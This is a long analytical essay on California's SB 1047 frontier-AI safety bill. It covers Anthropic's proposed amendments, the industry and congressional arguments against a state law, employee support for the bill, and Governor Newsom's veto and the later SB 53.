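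OpenAI would also have struggled to argue that the criminals could have used the other model, because the bill did not treat a rival's covered model as a public source of information. It could still have argued that its own model did not "materially enable" the attack, but that would have been hard to prove if the criminals had used that model. The bill also banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, with no exception for a company whose rivals had already released a riskier one.

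## Anthropic's case for requiring a protocol but not its contents

In its letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic proposed that California require every developer of a very expensive model to publish a safety protocol and be honest about whether it followed it. Each developer would decide what its protocol contained, but would share the liability if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe. Wiener accepted about half of the changes Anthropic asked for, including the clause that made the quality of a protocol evidence of whether the developer had taken reasonable care.

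### The argument of the July letter

Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, sent the letter as "support if amended". Anthropic did not support the bill as it stood. It promised to support it if Wiener made all the changes on its list, and kept its options open if he made only some. The reasoning went as follows:

1. Most current models cannot cause a catastrophe, but near-future ones probably could. Companies don't have strong enough reasons of their own to prevent this, so a law is needed.
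2. Safety frameworks work, at a cost that any company training a covered model can bear, and the bill's protocols resemble them. Every frontier developer should have such a plan, the public should get an honest account of it, and the developer should have an incentive to make it effective. Anthropic called this the bill's "safety core".
3. Nobody yet knows what the best plan contains, because best practices in AI safety are still "the subject of original scientific research".
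4. A state that dictates the contents may therefore get them wrong, and companies would spend their effort complying with a mistake.
5. Developers know their own models better than an agency would. The law should hold them responsible for actual catastrophes and let them work out how to prevent one.

To support the third step, Anthropic cited its difficulty applying its own RSP, even though its leaders, including chief executive Dario Amodei, had worked on the policy for months. The bill's 3 July text, to which Anthropic was responding, required the protocol to identify "specific tests and test results" before training began. If that text had applied in 2023, Anthropic would have had to commit to the placeholder tests it later replaced.

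The July text let a developer modify its protocol as long as it sent the state a new copy within 10 business days. That makes Anthropic's fear of "locking the industry in" to poor practices look exaggerated. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a clause-by-clause commentary on LessWrong, also questioned Anthropic's request for less exact test descriptions, doubting that a company could reliably carry out a procedure that would take a lot of extra work to write down precisely.

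### Enforcement before and after a catastrophe

Anthropic objected most strongly to pre-harm enforcement. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for any violation from 2026, even if nobody had suffered harm. A developer that had spent $200 million on computing could have owed $20 million if a court thought its tests gave too little assurance. Anthropic accepted that pre-harm enforcement might suit a mature industry.

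It did not want to abolish pre-harm enforcement altogether. Under its proposal, the state could still have acted before any harm in three situations:

- The developer had failed to write, publish or implement a protocol.
- The developer had made materially false statements about its protocol.
- There was an imminent, catastrophic risk to public safety.

The word "implement" would have made a company's promises binding, whatever they were, but the company would have chosen how much to promise.

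The rest of the proposal depended on liability. After an event that caused mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage, a court would ask whether the protocol had fallen short of best practices or relevant standards in a way that materially contributed to the event. If so, the developer would share the liability even if a criminal had also played a part. Anthropic saw this mainly as a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law.

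A court would have to know what best practice was, but Anthropic had argued against state rules on the grounds that nobody knew. Anthropic expected best practices to emerge as companies published their protocols and learned from experience, which is reasonable if this happens before the first catastrophe. The LessWrong commentary also expressed uncertainty about who would judge a protocol's quality. It suggested that industry was less likely to capture the courts than an agency, but that the courts would have no experts in the field.

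Anthropic also thought its approach should appeal to "honest skeptics", who could choose, "at their own peril", not to guard against risks they did not believe in. This is the weakest part of the letter, because most of the people endangered by that choice would be outside the company.

### The Frontier Model Division

Anthropic argued that setting and enforcing standards before any harm occurred would require a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. It called the division's task "broad yet vague" and pointed out that the division would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models. Anthropic also said the division might hurt start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies, depending on its opinions or political agenda.

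Under the July text, the Division would have worked under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. Besides reviewing certifications, issuing standards and audit guidance, drafting jury instructions and charging fees, it would have:

- advised the Attorney General on possible violations
- published anonymised reports of safety incidents
- described which AI events might justify a state of emergency, and appointed a committee to advise the governor on declaring one
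- appointed a second committee on open-source AI, which could advise the legislature on tax credits
- updated the computing thresholds every year

None of this let the Division fine a company or block a release. Developers only had to "consider" its guidance, and the Attorney General decided whether to sue. But the Division could have had considerable influence. Its guidance could have spelled out "more specific components of" a developer's duties, it would have advised the Attorney General, and its draft jury instructions would have covered how juries should take its regulations into account. Anthropic was right that the Division was more than an advisory body, although "prescriptive" is too strong a word for guidance that a developer could consider and reject.

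Anthropic wanted to abolish the Division and leave the Government Operations Agency with only the power to raise the computing threshold after public comment. Wiener abolished the Division but gave the agency the three tasks that Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as the Division's most important: updating the thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. The agency could have lowered the threshold for computing operations as well as raised it. Its guidance had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute, but it could still have included "more specific components of" the developer's duties, a phrase kept from the earlier version. The Board stayed, with nine members instead of five.

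The other tasks disappeared. The Attorney General would have received compliance statements and incident reports without a specialist body to help interpret them, and the bill no longer required anyone to publish anonymised incident reports. This was a loss, because published reports might have helped other developers learn from failures, and publishing them had little to do with telling companies what to put in their protocols.

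### Sixteen requests and the enrolled text

Anthropic listed six major changes and a series of minor ones, sixteen separate requests in all. The table compares them with the California Legislature's enrolled text.

| What Anthropic asked for | What the enrolled bill contained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Make the protocol's quality a factor in reasonable care | Section 22606(b)(1) does so, in every case and not only after a catastrophe | Adopted |
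| Remove the rules on uniform pricing | No section 22605 | Adopted |
| Remove perjury and criminal penalties | A signed statement of compliance, with no perjury clause | Adopted |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy for five years, instead of filing it with the Division | Section 22603(a)(5) and (7), with a redacted copy also going to the Attorney General | Adopted |
| Let outsiders test a model before the developer has finished assessing it | Section 22603(b) exempts "reasonable evaluation" | Adopted |
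| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Abolished, with three of its tasks moved to the Government Operations Agency | Largely adopted |
| Expect less exact descriptions of tests before training | A testing procedure before training, and replicable detail before release | Largely adopted |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | A $10 million threshold, without the 10% alternative | Largely adopted |
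| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing protocols, false statements and imminent risks | Penalties need harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions are available for any violation | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of a model with "Full Securing" | No mention of either, but a court may order "any other relief" | Partly adopted |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from critical harm | No exclusion, but section 22603 gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract | Partly adopted |
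| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Contractors still covered, but they may use the developer's reporting process | Partly adopted |
| Remove the customer checks for cloud providers | Section 22604 keeps them | Not adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements and breaches of the protocol | Section 22607 also protects reports that a model is dangerous | Not adopted |
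| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Section 22602(g)(1)(D) keeps "other grave harms" | Not adopted |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Section 22603(g) allows 72 hours | Not adopted |

Wiener adopted eight of the requests wholly or largely, four partly and four not at all. Amodei later called the result "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill", which fits this count. Mowshowitz went further in *AI #78*, writing that Anthropic had got most of what it wanted. The two may have weighted the requests differently, since the bill no longer had the Division or penalties for harmless violations, which Anthropic had spent the most space attacking.

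Some of the smaller differences in the table would have mattered in practice. Suppose a company spends $40 million and uses 4 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a model that cost $1 billion to train. Under Anthropic's rule, the threshold would be $100 million and the company would have no new duties. Under the enrolled bill, it would become the developer of a new covered model.

Anthropic feared that the bill's whistleblower rules might lead employees to leak trade secrets or disrupt a company for reasons barely connected to catastrophic risk. But under its proposal, the bill would not have protected an employee who told the Attorney General that the company was faithfully following a dangerously weak protocol. The LessWrong commentary called it odd that a company should be free to silence such an employee. The enrolled bill protected employees in this situation "even if the employer is not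 out of compliance with any law". When companies write their own rules, their staff are among the few people who can tell whether the rules are good enough, so this protection would have been more valuable under Anthropic's design than under Wiener's.

The LessWrong author accepted Anthropic's complaint that the customer checks duplicated federal rules, provided those rules did not depend on an executive order that the next president could repeal. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had called for checks on foreign customers.

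Anthropic argued from its experience of launching models that a 72-hour deadline for incident reports would distract the people dealing with the incident. The alternative was 15 days. A short first notice followed by a fuller report might have met both sides' concerns, but neither side's text provided for this.

Wiener explained his choices only in general terms. Just before the August amendments, he told the journalist Garrison Lovely that his team felt positive about the "bulk" of Anthropic's proposals, but he was reluctant to give up pre-harm enforcement entirely (*California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, 2024). Afterwards he said in a statement that he believed he had "addressed the core concerns" of Anthropic and others in the industry (Silicon Republic, *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions*).

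### The August letter

In a letter to Governor Newsom on 21 August, Amodei wrote that Anthropic now believed the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". He thought companies like his could probably bear the costs of compliance. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* treated the letter as an endorsement, though Amodei did not ask Newsom to sign the bill and presented the letter as help with the governor's decision.

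Amodei saw three benefits in the bill. It would make every covered developer adopt a protocol and be honest about it, when some companies had none and others were vague about theirs. It would also clarify that developers may share responsibility for foreseeable misuse of their models, and tie that responsibility to the quality of their protocols. And it would push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk as well as in more capable models.

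Amodei overstated part of the first benefit. He wrote that nothing stopped companies from making misleading statements about their protocols. Section 22607(a)(3) would have prohibited such statements only where they already violated another provision of state law, so it would have added little. The signed statement of compliance and the audit would have done more to keep companies honest.

He still objected to the customer checks, the incident deadline and the whistleblower rules, and worried that audits would bring back some of the old pre-harm enforcement. He also objected to the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm, although he accepted that it was much narrower than the earlier provisions.

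His worry makes sense for the vaguest duties. An Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop a release because the safeguards fell short of reasonable care, and the judge would have had to settle a scientific dispute under time pressure. But after the August amendments, an injunction was also the main way to make a company publish a protocol, because failing to publish no longer carried a penalty if it caused no harm. Anthropic wanted the state to enforce that duty before any harm occurred. If Wiener had removed injunctions without restoring some penalties, the bill's core safety duty would have been almost unenforceable. Limiting injunctions to Anthropic's three situations would have met the company's objection without creating this problem.

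Amodei thought the remaining burdens were manageable if the state used its powers judiciously, and he urged it to concentrate on catastrophic risk. He also criticised the bill's supporters, arguing that SB 1047 had attracted so much opposition partly because they had realised too late how much unnecessary rules could harm their cause. In September 2025 Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, the later California law, citing the lessons of SB 1047.

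### Writing a weak protocol and waiting

Many people who worried about catastrophic risk were unhappy with the July letter. Lovely quoted a report in Vox that the letter was a "major disappointment" to safety groups, which had expected Anthropic to welcome oversight. A researcher at a leading AI company told him that colleagues working on safety seemed to support the bill and were "annoyed with the Anthropic letter". Lovely also noted that Anthropic belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill.

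Critics of this approach were mainly concerned that a company could write a weak protocol and face no consequences until a disaster happened. For example, a developer could spend $200 million on computing and publish a one-page protocol that promises only to "test each model for serious risks before release". It could keep that promise by running tests for an afternoon, then release the model in 2026.

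- Under the July text, the protocol would have failed several of the bill's requirements. The Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to $20 million at once, but a court could not have ordered the developer to fix the protocol until there was harm or an imminent threat.
- Under Anthropic's proposal, the developer would have obeyed the law. The state could have stepped in only if the risk was imminent and catastrophic. After a catastrophe, the feeble protocol would have counted heavily against the company.
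- Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order a proper protocol, but could not have obtained a penalty without harm or an imminent threat.

The critics were therefore right about Anthropic's proposal, but they had a much weaker case against Wiener's final bill. The enrolled bill still required testing and safeguards before release, and the Attorney General could still have gone to court to enforce those duties. The critic de Castro e Silva therefore went too far in ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* when he said that the amended bill encouraged a "reactive, ex-post approach" to safety. So did Silicon Republic when it reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe.

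The LessWrong commentary described pre-harm enforcement as the bill's main mechanism for preventing catastrophes. It acknowledged that the state could also use this mechanism to impose unjustified costs, and expressed uncertainty about how likely the Attorney General was to sue over a bad testing plan. In its view, the bill would have much less effect, good or bad, if Wiener accepted everything Anthropic wanted.

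One reader of that commentary used figures to illustrate the limits of liability as a deterrent. A developer worth $5 billion that causes $1 billion of damage can pay for it, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it the right incentive. If it causes $400 billion of damage, it can pay at most $5 billion, or 1.25%. A safeguard that cut the chance of that larger disaster from 2% to 1% would save society $4 billion on average but save the company only $50 million, so a company guided by money alone would refuse to spend $60 million on it. The reader proposed penalising companies for taking the risk, as regulators already do with nuclear power plants that break safety rules without having an accident.

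Anthropic could reply that a fine does not help if the regulator punishes the wrong thing. It could add that companies also have reputations and consciences, and that developers might learn caution from a series of smaller disasters before a very large one. The same reader thought developers might learn this way, but not if models improved too quickly. Anthropic's own policy chief, Jack Clark, had already given a reason not to rely on companies' good intentions. Lovely quotes him as telling Vox in 2023 that "the incentives of corporations are horrendously warped, including ours".

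Amodei conceded part of the critics' argument in August, when he called public disapproval a "very soft incentive" for companies that only had to disclose their practices. He also wanted harder incentives, and suggested stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing disasters, or regulation of insurance. Compulsory insurance would partly address the $400 billion problem, because an insurer would charge a careless developer more before anything went wrong. It would also be a form of pre-harm enforcement, carried out by insurers instead of the state. But it would work only if insurers could price the risk accurately, and the sums might be too large for them to cover.

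In the August letter, Amodei thought serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, and that best practices might be settled enough for prescriptive rules in as little as two to three. On those estimates, serious misuse could become possible a year or more before the rules were ready. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, with its level 3 safeguards, nine months after the letter. Another reader of the LessWrong commentary had warned that if advanced AI was only two or three years away, a state that waited until then would need another two or three years to build an agency. A Frontier Model Division that could only study, publish and advise might have been a reasonable compromise, since it would have gained some experience by then without dictating what companies put in their protocols.

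## The case against a state law, and the replies

Anthropic wanted California to pass a narrower law. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the industry's main trade groups and several of the state's Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Some of the objections in their letters were to a state making such a law, which Congress could have resolved by passing a similar one. Others, such as the objection that nobody yet knew how to test for catastrophic abilities, would have applied equally to a federal copy of SB 1047.

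### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Congress

OpenAI (2024) sent Wiener its letter on 21 August, two days after the amended text appeared. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI supported the aim of developing and deploying frontier models safely, but thought the federal government should regulate them.

Kwon's main argument was about mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which the bill included among its critical harms. He thought federal agencies should manage these risks because they have the specialists, and that federal and state governments would all end up with less expertise if states competed for the same few people.

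Kwon's concern about expertise is fair when applied to the Attorney General, whose lawyers would have had to judge whether a developer's tests for biological misuse were good enough. It is weaker against the rest of the bill, because developers would have done the testing themselves and the state's guidance had to be consistent with NIST's. Senator Wiener had also just dropped the Frontier Model Division, the body most likely to have hired such experts. His office answered that testing for catastrophic abilities could only strengthen national security. It attached endorsements from John Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, and Andrew Weber, a former assistant secretary of defense for nuclear, chemical and biological programmes.

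Wiener also claimed that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", which is nearly right. Kwon objected to giving enforcement to the Attorney General and a role to the Board of Frontier Models, but he did not object to the testing, the protocol or the audits.

Kwon cited the voluntary commitments that OpenAI and other companies made at the White House in July 2023, along with several international agreements. He did not mention OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's own plan for the weapons risks he was discussing. Under it, OpenAI's staff rated the risks and its chief executive decided what to do about them. If only federal agencies have the expertise to manage such risks, the framework was inadequate too. Kwon may have left it out because it looked so much like the bill's protocol, but he gave no reason.

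He also wrote that OpenAI had "signed on to" President Biden's executive order, which he described as including the voluntary commitments. Companies don't sign executive orders, and the commitments came three months before the order. The difference matters because nobody could enforce the commitments, while the order required developers of the largest models to report to the federal government.

To show that Congress was making progress, Kwon listed three bills that OpenAI supported. One would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to computing resources for research, and the third would have paid for AI education. As he described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or withhold one. Congress passed none of the three before its session ended.

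William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo attacked this part of the case the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). Both had resigned from OpenAI because they no longer trusted it to develop AI safely. They wrote that the federal proposals did nothing to stop a company from releasing a product that would foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and that OpenAI knew this. They also pointed out that Congress could override California's law if it ever passed its own. So the case for waiting for Congress depended on the harm a state law would do in the meantime.

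### A patchwork of laws, and companies leaving

Kwon answered that state laws would form a "patchwork" that slowed innovation. The software trade association SIIA (2024) and its allies had already made this argument in a joint letter of May 2024, warning that the bill would add confusion to an "already-fragmenting AI regulatory landscape". OpenAI (2025) repeated it in a letter to Newsom, asking him to imagine the Space Race with state-by-state rules on transistors.

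In 2024 the objection that state laws would conflict was mostly about laws that other states might pass later. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted SB 1047, which dealt mainly with how companies develop models, with other states' efforts to curb misinformation, abuse and discrimination in what AI systems produce. The bill therefore had little to conflict with. Complying would have become harder if other states had passed modified versions of it. A developer can usually satisfy several states' publication rules with one thorough document, but it would struggle if two states' courts disagreed about what counts as careful testing.

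Kwon suggested that states limit themselves to issues such as biased hiring software and deepfakes, and to building data centres and power plants. He compared AI to the telephone and the internet, which he said the federal government mainly regulates. But state commissions have long regulated local telephone service, and California passed its own internet privacy law in 2018. Wiener cited that law as a precedent. He agreed that Congress would ideally handle AI, but said that by OpenAI's reasoning Californians would have had no protection for their data.

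Wiener also used the privacy law to answer Kwon's claim that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave. The industry had made the same prediction in 2018, he said, and it never came true. Moving would not have helped a company, because the bill applied to anyone doing business in California. Saunders and Kokotajlo added that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out.

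Other opponents predicted wider economic harm. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in technology. The trade associations SIIA and CTA (2024) told Newsom it would hurt California's economy and national security. These forecasts are hard to test because the bill never took effect. Anthropic, which expected to have to comply, thought it could bear the cost.

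### Members of Congress ask the state to defer

Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, was the ranking member, or senior Democrat, on the House Science Committee. On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its current form. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, also issued a statement against it.

Four days later Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, who had also signed the first letter, wrote to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the California Assembly (Lofgren and Eshoo, 2024). They recalled that they had defended California's privacy laws and its special powers under the Clean Air Act when others in Congress wanted to override them. They thought AI was different because the federal interest was substantial and only the federal government could negotiate rules with other countries.

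They also argued that people could get around a state law. If California restricted the release of a dangerous open model, someone could publish it in another state and Californians could download it. But the bill covered any company doing business in California, so only developers that did no business there could have avoided it. These would have included some foreign laboratories, but few of the American companies able to spend $100 million on training a model.

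In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that he found it surprising that members of a Congress "mired in gridlock" on AI would try to block a state. After the veto, Lofgren said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) that Congress and the administration were "both moving on AI governance". Within four months, Trump had taken office and revoked Biden's AI order. Wiener had warned of this in the summer of 2024, noting that the Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

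### Whether the science was ready

Lofgren's other objection would apply equally to a federal law. In a letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024), she wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". She argued that standards, benchmarks and evaluations were too undeveloped for a company to confirm with confidence that a system could cause a critical harm. A law that made companies liable based on such tests would therefore be premature, and might not protect anyone.

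Meta had made much the same argument in a letter to Wiener on 25 June. Rob Sherman, a vice president and deputy chief privacy officer, criticized the bill for "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He wrote that industry and governments were still working out which benchmarks to use.

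Lofgren wrote that the bill required companies to adhere to voluntary guidance from industry and NIST, but since June the bill had only required them to consider that guidance. Her wider point didn't depend on this error. When she wrote, the protocol still had to give "reasonable assurance" against critical harm, and no test available in 2024 could have supported that assurance.

The August amendments addressed much of the objection, because "reasonable care" depends on what a careful company could do with the tests it has. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged the improvement but told Rivas that AI safety was still "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that there was too little evidence to justify such a restrictive law.

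The companies' frameworks support her description of the science. Anthropic's tests for autonomy were placeholders, OpenAI's examples had blanks where the numbers should be, and Google DeepMind had not yet written its tests. But OpenAI and Anthropic were already using such tests to decide whether to release models. If the tests were good enough for that, a law could reasonably require companies to run them carefully and keep records; if not, the public had little reason to trust the frameworks either.

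A company can, however, replace a bad test within days, while a legislature may take years to correct a bad law. This is a strong argument against a law that prescribes particular tests, but SB 1047 let each developer choose its own. The weak science would have caused more trouble in the ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", because a judge or auditor would have had to decide a question that researchers had no agreed way of answering.

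Waiting for better evidence, as some opponents wanted, also carried a risk. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the researcher Yoshua Bengio, says that precautions based on limited evidence may turn out to be unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if models improve suddenly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage in its later analysis of SB 53. How people weigh these two risks depends largely on how soon they expect dangerous models. In August 2024, Anthropic's chief executive thought serious misuse might be one to three years away.

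Lofgren thought the bill was aimed at the wrong dangers. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties, and plenty of evidence that AI already contributed to discrimination, misinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. But in the same session California was considering separate bills on several of those problems, and Roll Call later reported that Newsom signed 17 AI bills that year. Past harm is also a poor guide to models that have not been built, and SB 1047's threshold covered only models larger than those on the market.

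Lofgren and Eshoo proposed controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons instead. Such controls would be valuable whether or not a state regulated AI, since a criminal with complete instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials and equipment. They would not address cyberattacks or autonomous crime, which require no laboratory.

In a letter published by the trade group NetChoice (2024), the signatories accepted that the August amendments were made in good faith but said they could not fix the bill's basic problem, that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". Anthropic's framework also regulated development, and more strictly, since the company promised to stop training if its security fell behind, while the enrolled bill allowed training to continue. A law against misuse alone would also come too late for the worst cases, because another criminal charge is unlikely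 to deter someone willing to release a pathogen.

### Meta, Google and responsibility for other people's changes

Meta had more at stake than OpenAI in the rules on open models because it published the weights of its Llama models. People had downloaded them more than 300 million times, according to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024).

*Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) summarises Sherman's argument that the bill would make developers liable for events they were not equipped to prevent. In Sherman's view, companies would respond by keeping their models private, leaving start-ups that build on free models with only a handful of expensive ones. The eight members of Congress agreed, calling it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do with their products" (*Members of Congress pushed back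 on California's AI bill*, Roll Call, 2024).

Sherman was writing about the June text. Under the August amendments, a company that fine-tuned someone else's model on a very large scale took over the duties, and the bill's wording did not seem to cover copies fine-tuned at a cost of $10 million or less.

These altered copies matter most, because removing safeguards costs little. If a criminal downloaded a covered model and spent $50,000 removing its safeguards, the developer could have argued that the bill did not cover the altered copy. The developer would still have had to explain in its protocol how its tests accounted for such changes, and to take reasonable care over safeguards before release. So by August the bill had addressed much of Sherman's complaint, partly by leaving a gap where the danger from open models is greatest.

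The members of Congress added that developers could not certify outcomes without undermining users' privacy. The loss of privacy is real, since a company can spot misuse only by watching how people use its model. But the companies had already accepted it. Anthropic, for example, had planned to monitor the use of its level 3 models automatically.

CalMatters quoted Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the data company Databricks, who predicted that if the bill passed, open models from overseas, probably China, would overtake American ones within a year. Three of the top six open models already came from China, according to a ranking method he had helped devise. Chinese companies now make the leading open models even though the bill never became law, but passing it might have hastened the change.

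Lofgren also argued that no entrepreneur would build a product on an AI model that its developer could switch off. Yet businesses do this whenever they build on a model that runs on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers.

Google opposed the bill. Its head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to the Assembly and Newsom's staff in June that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks, according to Korte and Gardiner. CalMatters quotes the company as saying the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Google DeepMind had published its Frontier Safety Framework a month before the letter.

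In the passages that reporters quoted, neither Google nor Meta argued that a company's own framework made a law unnecessary, and OpenAI didn't either. Meta had no framework yet, though it had promised at the Seoul summit in May to write one. Anthropic relied most on its own framework in the debate, using it to argue that the state should require one from everybody.

### Had the companies already promised it?

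Wiener replied to OpenAI that the bill asked the large laboratories to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their biggest models for catastrophic risks. Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote more broadly that developers had "largely agreed to" the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul, and that the bill differed mainly in forcing them to show the public they were keeping their word.

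The table sets the main duties in the enrolled bill beside what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised by August 2024.

| Duty in the enrolled bill | What the companies had promised | What the bill added |
|---|---|---|
| Test for catastrophic abilities | All three promised tests, though Google DeepMind's were still to come | A testing procedure in place before training |
| Hold back a dangerous model | Anthropic and OpenAI set conditions for release; Google DeepMind promised a response plan | A ban the developer could not waive |
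| Secure the model's weights | All three, in varying detail | A court could judge whether the security was reasonable |
| Publish a safety plan | All three had done so | A duty to follow the plan as written |
| Be able to shut down every copy it controls | Conditions for pausing, but no general promise of this ability | The ability, before training began |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | OpenAI promised audits of its risk ratings, with no date | Yearly audits of all the main safety duties, with a report to the Attorney General |
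| Protect whistleblowers | OpenAI had an internal policy | Legal protection, even where the company had broken no law |
| Answer in court for failures | Nothing | Penalties, damages and court orders |

Wiener's sentence is accurate because he limited it to testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly promised to test, and Google DeepMind had promised to start soon. Meta and the other companies that signed at Seoul had promised to set out how they would assess such risks, and had until early 2025 to publish their plans. Meta's complaint in June that the benchmarks did not exist was consistent with that promise, because it still had time to find some.

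Saunders and Kokotajlo's version is less accurate. Nothing the companies had signed made them liable to the state or bound them to yearly audits. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice told CalMatters that "liability is alien to tech." The bill's main safety duties matched the companies' frameworks, but its means of enforcing them were almost entirely new, and it was the enforcement that worried opponents.

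A company can sincerely keep a promise and still object to a law that enforces it, because the company can rewrite its own policy, but not the law, when it turns out to be wrong, as Anthropic had done with its placeholder tests. But opponents sometimes exaggerated what the bill would do to companies that made mistakes. In its veto request of 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill imposed liability "regardless of culpability", although most of its duties by then required only reasonable care. More than 130 start-up founders had signed a letter claiming that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. The actual provision covered lying to the state under penalty of perjury, and Wiener had removed it in August.

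The shutdown duty went beyond the companies' promises, but it would have been easy to meet for models on a developer's own servers. The whistleblower rules also went further but drew almost no opposition. CalMatters noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them in their long letters to legislators, and Lofgren and Eshoo supported them. Anthropic, however, wanted them narrower. Objecting would have been especially awkward for OpenAI, because Vox had recently reported that the company made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing stock worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI later dropped those terms.

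Lofgren and Eshoo also praised the new requirement to publish the protocol because they thought it would make the risks of frontier systems clearer. Even the bill's leading critics in Congress therefore accepted that the state could make companies disclose their plans, though they still objected to the duties that went beyond disclosure.

Wiener wanted to make the promises binding because, he told legislators, "we don't know who will run these companies in a year or five years" or what profit pressures they would face. Within two years OpenAI had allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a rival was careless, and Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. Wiener was right about the pressure, though both companies still had the same chief executives when they made these changes.

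### Support from inside the companies

Saunders and Kokotajlo wrote that OpenAI had deployed GPT-4 in India in violation of its own safety procedures. According to CalMatters, Microsoft made an early version available to a few thousand users there in 2022 without the required approval. "I don't think the company should be trusted to follow their own procedures appropriately," Kokotajlo said.

He believed that SB 1047 would either have prevented the violation or led an employee to report it promptly. That is doubtful, because GPT-4 was probably too small for the bill to cover. Wiener had put the largest models of early 2024 at about a tenth of the bill's threshold. For a model above the threshold, the bill would have made such a lapse a breach of the law and protected anyone who reported that the model was dangerous.

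Saunders and Kokotajlo also accused OpenAI of bad faith, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had repeatedly called for regulation and now opposed it. TechCrunch's *Disappointed but not surprised* reported that OpenAI strongly disagreed with their description of its position. The charge is too strong, since Altman had asked Congress for regulation and OpenAI was still asking for federal rules. But the bills OpenAI chose to support gave them reason to doubt how much it wanted those rules soon.

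Elon Musk endorsed the bill on 26 August, writing on X that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass it. He added that he had supported regulating AI for more than twenty years. His company xAI was training large models and would probably have had to comply, so he was accepting a burden on his own business. But he was also suing OpenAI, one of the bill's main opponents, and xAI had not yet published a safety framework. His support is therefore weak evidence that the bill matched what companies were already doing.

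A larger group of staff publicly backed the bill on 9 September, when it was on Newsom's desk. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that about 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta had signed a statement of support. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing Award winner who had left Google; Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI; and xAI's head of legal affairs. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113 signatories at publication. Citing the San Francisco Standard, it reported that 37 of them worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind.

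The 37 signatures are the most telling, because these employees were publicly contradicting their employers. But they were a tiny share of those companies' staff, and people with strong views are the most likely to sign. The statement is most persuasive on the question Meta had raised. Its signatories wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to adopt reasonable safeguards. Many of them knew from their own work how such testing was done. They had less expertise on whether yearly audits and lawsuits by the Attorney General were a good way to make companies do it, and the passages that Axios quoted do not discuss either.

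## What was enacted after the veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate, but he supported the idea of safety protocols. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

### The governor's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate models by their cost and computing power or by "the system's actual risks", and he preferred the second. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as those the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

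The first reason is sound, because the bill left out cheaper models however dangerous they were. The second is weaker, because the same model can help with homework in one conversation and with a pathogen in another.

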